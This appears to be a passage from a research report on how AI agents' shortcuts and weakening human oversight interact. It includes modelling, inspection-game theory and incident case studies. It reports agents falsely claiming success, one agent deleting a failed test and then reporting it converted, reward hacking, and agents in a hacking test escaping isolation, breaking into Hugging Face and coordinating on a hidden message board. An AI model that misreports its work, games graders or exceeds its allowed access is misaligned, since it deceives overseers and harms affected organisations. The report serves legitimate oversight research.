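Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. Software could verify outcomes, such as whether the agent had changed a booking. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%) the agent claimed success in its closing message, in 753 it admitted failure, and in the rest its message was ambiguous. The agents succeeded in 82% of all runs, but someone who believed every clear claim of success would have estimated 89%. Advani classified the messages using a list of phrases, whose results matched human judgement on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

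False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Verification may discourage false claims, or the customer may have pointed out the problem before the agent could finish. Advani notes that isolating the cause would take more settings of this kind. In a second set of tasks, involving everyday apps, agents recorded success in 76% of the failures where they gave an explicit status, though those models, which included GPT-4o, were much older.

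The problem also occurs in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' logs. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the logs supported. This standard is strict, and a report on good code can fail it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked only for severe cases and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

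Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 unfaithful claims and found that 69% overstated success. These claims came from exchanges in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. The sample therefore has a selective labels problem, because it excludes false claims that no user questioned. The 37% figure doesn't have this weakness, since the researchers examined those reports whether or not the user had objected.

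Agents that review other people's work also often fail to report what they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in the runs that ended in such reports than in runs where they opened every file.

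Some false reports are probably honest mistakes that nothing in the logs would have alerted the agent to. Others are harder to excuse. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes cases in which a tool or file failed, the agent's log recorded that it had not found the information, and the agent gave a confident answer anyway. The researchers picked ten cases as illustrations, so these don't indicate how common the behaviour is. An undetected false report improves the agent's track record whatever the motive.

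These studies are good evidence that agents' reports make their work look better than it is. None measured whether people then check less, which is the other half of the link. They do suggest that a false report can backfire. In the exchanges Yang and colleagues traced, where users had challenged a claim, 40% of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

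### Which faults surface by themselves

Some faults in code eventually break something, so the system's record gets corrected even if nobody checks the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said it had fixed a missing database table. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and challenged the agent, which then found that its new routine had been discarding every instruction it was supposed to run.

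Other faults surface only by luck. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many it had submitted. It was counting attempts, and the search service was rejecting all of them. Leth, a developer, found out while looking for something else, and later realised that three features had shipped that quarter with the same kind of defect. A customer may notice a missing refund sooner, but might never complain. A deleted test, like the shut backup valve in Rasmussen's example, has no visible effect until somebody needs it.

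The delay matters because, in the meantime, overseers decide how much to check. In the two batches of 1,000 tasks from the start of this section, checks missed 24 and 73.6 faults. Suppose half of the missed faults eventually surface by themselves, after six months on average, with a constant chance of surfacing each day.

| Known faults per 1,000 tasks | At once | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
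|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier batch (4% faulty) | 16 | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Later batch (8% faulty) | 6 | 12 | 21 | 38 |

When overseers compare the batches at the same age, the worse one has the better record for about three months. After a year it is obvious which batch is worse, so the objection is right in this case, but for the first three months the overseers were reassured about the wrong batch. If fewer than about a fifth of the missed faults ever surface, the worse batch keeps the better record permanently.

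Experience with faults that were found quickly may also be a poor guide to later models, because developers can train away the faults that users complain about, and those that remain will tend to take longer to find.

The table also assumes that people trace every late fault back to the agent that made it. After six months, someone may have edited the code several times and a new model may have replaced the old one. The team will probably fix the fault as an ordinary bug, without adding it to any agent's record.

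## What happens when both effects operate at once

Training responds to how much overseers catch, and overseers respond to the faults they see. Two equations illustrate what can happen when both responses occur in the same workplace. The equations are not based on data and their numbers are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on which figure the overseers watch.

### Two equations

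Let *x* be the share of an agent's tasks that contain a shortcut, *c* the share of tasks that overseers check, and *s* the chance that a check catches a shortcut that is there. (In the earlier formulas *c* was the catch rate. Here the catch rate is *sc*.) Let *d* be the threshold catch rate below which shortcuts earn more in training than honest work, 15% in the earlier example. Then *x* changes at the rate

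*a*(*d* − *sc*)

where *a* is the speed of training. This assumes that the company trains on its overseers' approvals. If the reward comes only from automated tests, *sc* drops out of the equation, and no loop can form through training.

For the overseers, suppose that workload pulls checking down with a constant force *m*, while the faults they see push it up with strength *k*. They adjust at speed *b*. Some overseers watch the *rate*, meaning faults found per task checked, so that *c* changes at the rate

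*b*(*ksx* − *m*)

Others watch the *count*, meaning all the faults found that month, so that *c* changes at the rate

*b*(*kscx* − *m*)

The only difference is the extra *c*, which makes the count fall when overseers check less, as it did in the earlier comparison of two batches. If 4% of tasks contain a shortcut, and overseers check 30% of tasks at random and catch half of the shortcuts in those tasks, they find 6 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks, or 2 per 100 checks.

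At the balance point, neither side changes. The first equation then gives *sc* = *d*, so with *s* = 50% the overseers check 30% of the work. The second gives *x* = *m*/(*ks*) for overseers who watch the rate and *x* = *m*/(*kd*) for those who watch the count. The numbers below use a different *m* for each kind of overseer so that both balance at 4% shortcuts.

### Steady cycles and growing swings

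What happens after a small disturbance depends on four effects near the balance point.

| | Overseers watch the rate | Overseers watch the count |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of *x* on the change in *x* | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of *c* on the change in *x* | −*as* | −*as* |
| Effect of *x* on the change in *c* | *bks* | *bkd* |
| Effect of *c* on the change in *c* | 0 | *bsm*/*d* |
| Trace | 0 | *bsm*/*d* |
| Determinant | *abks*² | *abksd* |

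The *trace* is the sum of the effects that the two quantities have on themselves. The *determinant* is the product of those two effects minus the product of the effects the quantities have on each other. When the determinant is positive, as it is in both columns, a disturbance dies away if the trace is negative and grows if it is positive. If the trace is zero, the system cycles at constant amplitude with a period of 2π/√determinant.

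The trace is zero if overseers watch the rate but positive if they watch the count, because checking less then turns up fewer faults, which leads them to check even less.

For example, let *a* = 0.2 and *bk* = 20. Each round, the company trains the agent, then the overseers review the new version and adjust how much they check. A busy period has just cut checking from 30% to 20%.

| Round | Watch the rate: shortcuts | Watch the rate: checked | Watch the count: shortcuts | Watch the count: checked |
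|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 5.0% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 40% | 6.2% | 17% |
| 3 | 4% | 40% | 7.5% | 18% |
| 4 | 3% | 30% | 8.7% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% | 9.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 4% | 20% | 9.5% | 47% |
| 8 | 5% | 40% | 3.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| 13 | 5% | 30% | 0% | 26% |
| 16 | 3% | 30% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 16.4% | 0% |

The overseers who watch the rate of shortcuts notice the rise at once and check more. They overshoot, then check less when shortcuts become rare, and after six rounds they are checking as much as they did at the start.

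Overseers who watch the number of faults they find check even less in round 1, because they find 5 per 1,000 tasks instead of the usual 6. By the time the count alarms them, shortcuts have more than doubled. They then check nearly every task, and shortcuts disappear. After finding nothing for several rounds, they cut checking to zero. Near the balance point, each full swing is about nine times as large as the one before.

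The exact cycle in the left-hand columns is fragile because nothing returns it to a particular size after a disturbance. Another busy period could make it larger or smaller, and a run of bad luck could reduce checking to zero here too.

### The trap at zero

Once overseers who watch the number of detected faults stop checking, nothing prompts them to start again. They find no faults however many there are, and their workload remains. In the table, shortcuts then rise by 3 percentage points every round while the number of detected faults stays at zero.

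Overseers who watch the fault rate also get stuck once they stop checking, because they then have no faults per check to react to. The equation for these overseers doesn't show this because it treats the fault rate as known, so *ksx* keeps rising even when *c* is zero.

Once overseers have stopped checking, they start again only if someone notices harm without checking. Suppose some shortcuts cause visible trouble in the same round, and overseers react to it as they would to a fault they had found. With these numbers, they start checking again once such trouble arises in more than 6 of every 1,000 tasks. If 5% of shortcuts cause visible trouble, shortcuts must pass 12% of tasks, which takes three rounds from round 16. If 1% do, shortcuts must pass 60% of tasks, which takes 19 rounds from the same point. The renewed checking may not last if the extra care that follows a visible failure fades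 as quickly as it seemed to in the Python experiment.

### A rule that pulls checking back

Suppose a company has a rule that overseers should check a fixed share *f* of the work, and each round the rule closes a fraction *r* of the gap between *f* and the share *c* they actually check. This adds *r*(*f* − *c*) to the second equation. For overseers who watch the rate, the trace becomes −*r*, so any such rule makes the otherwise endless cycle die away.

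For overseers who watch the count, the trace becomes

(*bm* − *rf*) × *s*/*d*

which is negative only if *rf* exceeds *bm*. Here *rf* is the upward pull of the rule when nobody is checking anything, and *bm* is the downward pull of the workload. So the rule stabilises the balance point exactly when it is strong enough to get overseers out of the trap at zero.

In the example, the workload reduces checking by 12 percentage points in a round without faults. If *f* is 30%, the rule has to close more than 40% of the gap each round to prevent a collapse. If it closes 60%, shortcuts peak at 5.7% after the same busy period, fall to 3.0%, and then settle toward 4% in shrinking swings. A rule that closes 20% only slows the collapse. A written policy that managers ignore when everyone is busy is presumably a weak rule like this.

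*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes something similar for security analysts. Its design would hide some items from tired analysts but periodically force them to review a sample anyway, partly to keep their judgement of the automation accurate. The paper treats its core claim, that workplace conditions predict when people will review badly, as a hypothesis to test.

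### When the loop reinforces itself

With both kinds of overseer, more shortcuts by the agent lead to more checking, which leads to fewer shortcuts. This is a corrective loop, not a reinforcing one in the strict sense. The collapse in the right-hand columns comes from the overseers' reaction to their own falling count.

The loop reinforces itself only if more shortcuts lead to less checking. This can happen if shortcuts become harder to catch as they spread. Suppose their share doubles from 4% to 8% while the chance that a check catches one falls from 50% to 20%. Overseers then find 1.6 shortcuts per 100 checks instead of 2, so even those who sensibly base their checking on that rate will check less.

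Both cross-effects are now negative, so less checking leads to more shortcuts, which in turn reduce checking. The determinant also becomes negative, and a small disturbance grows without swinging back, though it can grow in either direction. A push toward more checking would make shortcuts rarer and easier to spot, so overseers would find more faults per check and check still more.

This requires *s* to fall by a larger proportion than *x* rises, which is a fairly demanding condition. Reward pressure favours the shortcuts that checks miss, but nobody has measured whether it does so quickly enough to meet that condition.

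### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied close relatives of this model for decades. In an *inspection game*, one player gains by breaking a rule and another can spend resources to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to 1960s work on arms control and describes later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a player gains 4 points by breaking a rule and loses 10 if caught, while the inspector loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 4 for each catch. If the inspector never inspects, the other player does better by breaking the rule. If that player always breaks it, the inspector does better by inspecting. But if the inspector always inspects, the other player does better by complying, and the inspector then does better by not inspecting. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium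 is *mixed*, meaning each player chooses at random. The inspector inspects 40% of the time (4/10), which leaves the other player indifferent between breaking the rule and complying. The other player breaks the rule 25% of the time (1/4), which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

If the penalty doubles to 20, the inspection rate falls to 20%, but the violation rate stays at 25%. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) concluded more generally that changing one player's payoffs changes the *other* player's behaviour in equilibrium. His example was speeding when the police might be on patrol. Drivers who treat the police like the weather commit what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because the police, unlike the weather, respond to how people drive.

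The two-equation model has the same property. With overseers who watch the rate, the balance point for shortcuts is *m*/(*ks*), which does not depend on the threshold *d*. A larger training penalty lowers *d*, but its only long-run effect is that overseers check less. With overseers who watch the count, a larger penalty increases shortcuts. If it halves *d* from 15% to 7.5%, shortcuts at the balance point double from 4% to 8%, because it now takes twice as many to produce the 6 detected faults that keep the overseers checking. Also with these overseers, improving the checks enough to double *s* halves the amount of checking and leaves the share of shortcuts unchanged.

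These results describe equilibria and may not hold for a system that never settles into one. In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debate whether a two-person game played once is an adequate model. Bianco thought the players should meet repeatedly.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces the two rational players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. This is closer to training, which doesn't require a model to reason about its opponent. In very large populations, crime and inspection circle the mixed equilibrium forever, and their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. This happens because, as in the left-hand columns above, neither quantity affects its own growth near the equilibrium.

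In smaller populations, chance eventually pushes the system out of its cycle and into a state where everyone in each group does the same thing. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, very large penalties usually eliminated crime, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, while moderate penalties worked worst. The size of the penalty therefore did matter in this case.

When inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, the result depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is too rare for inspection to be worthwhile, inspectors are likely to all stop inspecting, and crime then takes over completely. This is another route into the trap at zero, and it starts from a *good* record. It assumes that people only ever copy one another, so nobody tries inspecting again once the last inspector has stopped, though in a real team someone probably would.

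Inspectors do better if they can commit to a policy in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call inspector leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as visits remain. The equivalent here is to fix the checking rate above 30%, in which case shortcuts disappear. But the overseers would then be checking nearly a third of the work and finding nothing, and someone would propose cutting the checks to save money.

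### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models of trust in AI mostly reproduce parts of this picture. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and lets users and AI developers adapt to each other. Developers choose between safe and unsafe systems, and users choose whether to adopt a system and how often to check it. The outcome depends on the cost of a check. In one set of simulations, where a safe system is worth 4 to a user, developers keep choosing safe systems when checks cost little. When a check costs 0.5, safety and vigilance rise and fall in cycles. When it costs 1, most users stop checking, developers exploit this, and users then abandon the technology.

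The two-equation model leaves out that last step. Users who can stop using a system can protect themselves without finding each fault, although they also lose the system's benefits. Bashir and colleagues also found that it helped when some users checked every time until they had seen three safe results, and a quarter of the time after that. Even a minority of such users kept developers from switching to unsafe systems if checks were not too expensive. The developers in this model are companies choosing a strategy, so the model is only an analogy for the training of a single agent.

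*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to training. It analyses a game between a solver, which may give a wrong but persuasive answer, and an auditor, which must use resources to check. Penalising the solver makes bad answers rarer, which weakens the auditor's reason to audit. The game has a mixed equilibrium, but the players generally do not settle into it.

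In a later experiment, two language models trained against each other on programming problems. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug. With two fixed sets of rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code stayed around 60%, close to where it began. When a controller kept adjusting the rewards, the share fell from 62% to 29%.

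So fixed rewards left the pair in a bad but steady state, without the swings the theory might suggest. Each condition had only one training run. On a separate benchmark, the adjusted solver again gave fewer wrong answers, but it declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall than one of the solvers trained with fixed rewards.

Checking can also decline without any contribution from the AI system. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. The AI's quality never changes, and people learn how good it is only when they verify. When seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers made doing so seem normal, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. In theory, a strong enough social effect creates two stable states, so checking would not recover when the social pressure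 eased. That did not happen in the simulations, apparently because the people differed too much from one another.

This is a reinforcing loop between colleagues. If hurried training made an agent worse over the same period, the result would be parallel drift with a dramatic collapse in checking, which an observer could easily mistake for a loop between the agent and its overseers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as decaying in proportion to the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. It treats this as a race between the decay and people's safety efforts. The model describes only one-way influence between verification and drift, because agents that have drifted do not directly cause people to verify less.

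### Unequal speeds

AI systems and their human oversight rarely change at the same pace. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours, while people's checking habits probably change over weeks, and a company policy or a law may take years to change.

Faster training shortens the cycles and widens the swings in shortcuts, but it does not by itself destabilise the model, since *a* appears in neither trace. If training becomes 100 times faster, a cycle takes a tenth as long, and shortcuts swing ten times as widely for the same swing in checking, at least until shortcuts hit zero. The overseers would see the agent's behaviour change sharply from week to week while their own habits hardly change.

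Very slow training is a problem for overseers who watch the count. If the agent changes less than about an eighth as fast as in the example, the swings disappear and checking keeps moving further from the balance point. After a busy period, checking can fall to zero before the agent has changed much. The record looks good throughout, and nobody is checking when the next release arrives.

Delay does more harm than speed. In the table, overseers react to faults in the current version. Suppose reports take a round to arrive, so the overseers who watch the rate react to faults in the previous version instead. Starting from the same 20%, they are checking 70% of the work four rounds later, and each swing is larger than the last. They do everything right, but their information is one release old. Since some faults take months to surface, this may be the most realistic way for a sensible overseer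 to end up with an unstable system.

Faster adaptation also reduced safety in Bashir and colleagues' simulations of users and developers who learn by trial and error. When both groups learned four times as fast, all developers were unsafe once the cost of a check reached 1.5, because users settled on blind trust before the occasional checkers could show that checking was worthwhile. When both groups instead experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2.

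An agent may not need training to respond to a lapse in oversight. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) includes a strategy that cooperates until its partner stops monitoring and then defects, which the paper compares to scheming by AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect. Such an agent would react within a single session, so keeping its weights fixed would not prevent this.

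Skills and rules change slowly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats human capability and delegation to AI as two quantities that affect each other. In its model, human capability collapses abruptly once AI capability passes a critical level, while periodic AI failures help to preserve human capability by making people practise. In the two-equation model, losing skill lowers *s*. The share of tasks that must be checked to hold shortcuts steady is *d*/*s*, so it rises from 30% to 50% if *s* falls from 50% to 30%. Once *s* is below *d*, checking every task would not be enough.

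A rule written before that happened can remain stable and still become inadequate. Under the rule that closes 60% of the gap to a fixed level of 30%, the fall in *s* to 30% doubles the share of shortcuts at the balance point, from 4% to 8%. The swings still die away, and everyone complies with the rule as fully as the workload has always allowed.

### Telling a loop from parallel drift

Every version of joint drift can produce a graph of rising shortcuts and falling checks, so the graph alone is not enough to tell them apart. Timing helps a little, because checking peaks about a round after shortcuts do in the steady cycle above, while a common cause need not produce a regular lag. But a common cause could produce one if a deadline affected the training data first and the reviewers a few weeks later.

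Researchers could get better evidence by deliberately changing one side and watching the other. To test whether checking affects the agent, they could train some copies on their own overseers' approvals and other copies on approvals from a separate panel that keeps checking at its original level. If shortcuts spread equally fast in both groups, the decline in the overseers' checking is not the cause. To test whether the agent affects checking, they could give some overseers the changing agent and others a frozen copy. If checking falls equally in both groups, the agent's behaviour is not the cause.

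| | Shortcuts depend on how overseers check | Checking depends on how the agent behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel drift | No | No |
| One-way influence, overseers to agent | Yes | No |
| One-way influence, agent to overseers | No | Yes |
| Corrective loop | Yes | Yes, more shortcuts bring more checking |
| Reinforcing loop | Yes | Yes, more shortcuts bring less checking |

Most companies have one model for all their users, so they can't give each team its own copy. They could instead randomise how often overseers check each type of task. For one training cycle, overseers might check 40% of database tasks and 10% of interface tasks, and the company would then see where shortcuts had increased after the next update. Habits learned on one type of task may spread to others, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

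Either way, a thorough audit has to count the shortcuts independently of the overseers, whose own record is biased. The audit would need about 1,900 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a shortcut rate of 4% from one of 6% at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more tasks if it missed some shortcuts. Each group would also need several trained copies, because two training runs can differ by luck.

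The effect of an agent's behaviour on its overseers is easier to test, since the test needs no training. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends letting the experimenter control the error rate. Its model predicts that checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so going from 8% to 4% shortens it by as many minutes as going from 2% to 1%. It also predicts that, beyond a certain point, a better AI model does not reduce the number of faults that well-calibrated workers let through, because they check less as the model improves. This is similar to Tsebelis's result on crime and policing.

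*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a software testbed that records people's trust in an AI system alongside an estimate of how far the system deserves it. Over 144 recorded steps, people's trust mostly did not respond when the system got worse. In one session, a participant's trust stayed at 0.88 while the estimate for the system fell to 0.49. The sessions were short, and reported trust is not a direct measure of how much people check the system. But if overseers do respond this weakly, *k* is close to zero, and the corrective half of the loop has almost no effect. Workload would then reduce checking at about the same rate whatever the agent did.

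## Cases tested for drift on both sides

Experiments can isolate one direction of influence, but they cannot show whether both occur together in a working organisation. Investigations of serious failures sometimes can, because they examine both the technology and the people. Five such failures are documented well enough to ask whether the technical side changed under pressure, whether checking weakened, and whether either change caused the other.

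On the second question, a check has weakened only if it used to be stronger. Investigators often find that a check never existed, which can be just as dangerous but isn't drift.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar plane was controlling the airspace at the time. Snook based his account of practical drift on this case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

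The force had been patrolling the no-fly zone for about three years. Its written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft flew in. Aircraft arriving from Turkey also had to change their radio frequency and identification code at the border. Army helicopter crews had fallen into the habit of entering before the sweep and keeping the frequency and code they used in Turkey. Controllers on the radar plane accepted this. The helicopters were hard to track anyway, since they flew low, landed often and disappeared behind mountains.

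The fighter pilots did not expect friendly aircraft in the zone that morning. Their electronic check did not identify the helicopters as friendly, and after a visual pass the pilots mistook them for Iraqi ones. The controllers did not intervene.

Snook argues that each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, which caused no trouble while the units seldom depended on one another. When they suddenly had to, each assumed the others were still following the original rules. The fighter pilots relied on a rule that kept helicopters out until the fighters had swept the area, and the helicopter crews relied on controllers to tell the fighter pilots that helicopters were there.

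So both the flying and the checking drifted. As at Zeebrügge, for the most part neither caused the other. The radio frequency is a partial exception, because the Army crews would presumably have changed it at the border if the controllers had insisted. Lax checking therefore helped the habit of not changing it persist, but it doesn't explain why the crews entered early.

Snook's case also shows how parallel drift can stay hidden from people who know perfectly well that they are cutting corners themselves.

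### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

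The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to guard against false alarms, and relied on the operator to react. The operator was looking down at a phone, as she had been for about a third of the drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

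Human oversight had weakened both in the car and among managers. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency among the contributing causes, a finding that fits the flight-simulator experiments. Video from one evening can't show when this operator's attention began to slip, but removing the second operator was a definite change in oversight.

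The software had serious faults, but the NTSB described nothing that rewarded it for faults an inattentive operator would miss. It would have misclassified Herzberg just as badly with an alert operator. The influence went only from the automation to the operator.

The drift at Uber could have run both ways if the company had trained its software to minimise operator takeovers. An operator watching a phone doesn't take over, so the software would have scored well for driving that an alert operator would have interrupted. Cursor's live training, where users' responses can change a coding agent's weights within hours, is much closer to that arrangement than Uber's setup was.

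### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that these ratings can favour agreeable answers.

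This is good evidence that the model changed under reward pressure, though OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report results without the user ratings. The ratings may have done so much damage only in combination with the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and ran an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving each to a different group of users. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. Those remarks led OpenAI to consider holding the update back, but it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

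The testers noticed a problem they could not yet name, but the people making the decision gave more weight to the numbers than to their concern. Nothing here suggests that the testers had become tired or complacent. Earlier uneventful updates might have made this one seem routine, and OpenAI did expect it to be fairly subtle, but its account does not show that its checking had declined.

The more important flaw was that users' approval helped to train the model and then helped to decide whether to release it. Suppose an update makes answers 1 point less useful and 2 points more flattering, and users' ratings reflect the sum. Ratings go up by 1 point in training and, for the same reason, by 1 point in the A/B test. The test therefore appears to confirm an improvement, even though the answers have become less useful.

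Influence therefore ran in both directions at least once. Users' ratings helped make the model more agreeable, and its agreeableness then helped it pass the release check. This is closer to a loop than anything in the first two cases, but it did not become self-reinforcing, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored an earlier version.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of answers to their test tasks. The agents ran on two models, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the tests would measure the models' full ability.

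In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI reviews the research model's training. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, especially when the intended tools were missing or broken. Some of this probing earned a positive reward. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it, which the grader counted as a success.

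The difficulty of the test made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This fits the earlier threshold calculation. If honest work never succeeds and the penalty for a caught shortcut equals the reward for an uncaught one, shortcuts bring more reward on average than honest work unless the grader catches at least half of them. If there is no penalty, they bring more reward at any catch rate below 100%.

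The test did not update the model's weights, so the agents must have brought these habits from training or picked them up from one another, and both seem to have happened. Messages from other agents led some to abandon their own tasks, much as cheating spread through the groups in Vaid's experiments after a teammate's cheating was accepted.

The human side is easier to follow in order.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
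|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to the message board; they advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and later broke into Hugging Face |
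| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |

Staff had therefore come across the message board twice before the outage, but the leaders handling the July response either did not know about it or did not understand its importance. The decision on 27 June looks bad now, but the staff were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack, so suspicious network activity may have looked like normal test activity.

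OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This gap in coverage does not show that oversight had declined, because the company had concentrated its monitoring on other uses. But the models had become more capable, and controls that might have contained an earlier model did not contain this one. OpenAI could therefore move closer to the boundary of safe operation without relaxing its controls.

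The missed warnings could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI continued training the new research models through May and June, while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI says agents trained during that period later found the new way of leaving messages, after the rebuild had wiped the old board. If the company had investigated fully in late May, it might have stopped training from reinforcing some of this behaviour. Nobody has tested that, for example by repeating the run without access to the message board or the internet.

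However, the agents do not seem to have adapted to human inattention. Some tried to deceive the automated graders by tampering with their outputs or logs, but OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Tasks and graders that rewarded shortcuts created the pressure, and people contributed mainly by not fixing them in time.

### Anthropic's incidents and its review backlog

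OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A later search found a fourth, from January. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew it was open.

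These incidents were nearly perfect examples of silent faults. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and the January incident went undiscovered until August. Anthropic generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts after testing. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs and found six involved in them. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem, so months of clean samples would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

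The clearest evidence about human checking comes from training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided which flags were correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

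This is a second way for weak checking to become training reward, and it doesn't involve users. It may also have a larger effect, because a user who approves one bad answer affects at most one example, while a reviewer who approves a flawed environment affects every attempt the model makes in it.

Workload is the obvious explanation for the backlog. Anthropic does not say how often reviewers dismissed correct flags, or whether they did so more often as the backlog grew. It also gives no sign that a good record had made them complacent. The company says it wants to make its flags more precise, so reviewers may instead have seen too many false alarms.

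Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. So rewarding shortcuts can produce this kind of behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the few flawed environments that escaped review caused the real incidents, and Anthropic presents them as only a partial explanation.

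In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic identified recklessness and *biased reasoning* as the models' two main failings. Biased reasoning is the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. For example, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. But mild forms of biased reasoning became less common during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, falling from 3.4% of attempts in the early stages to 2.0% in the late stages. Severe cases may not follow the same trend, but this decline is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which reward pressure steadily made the model worse.

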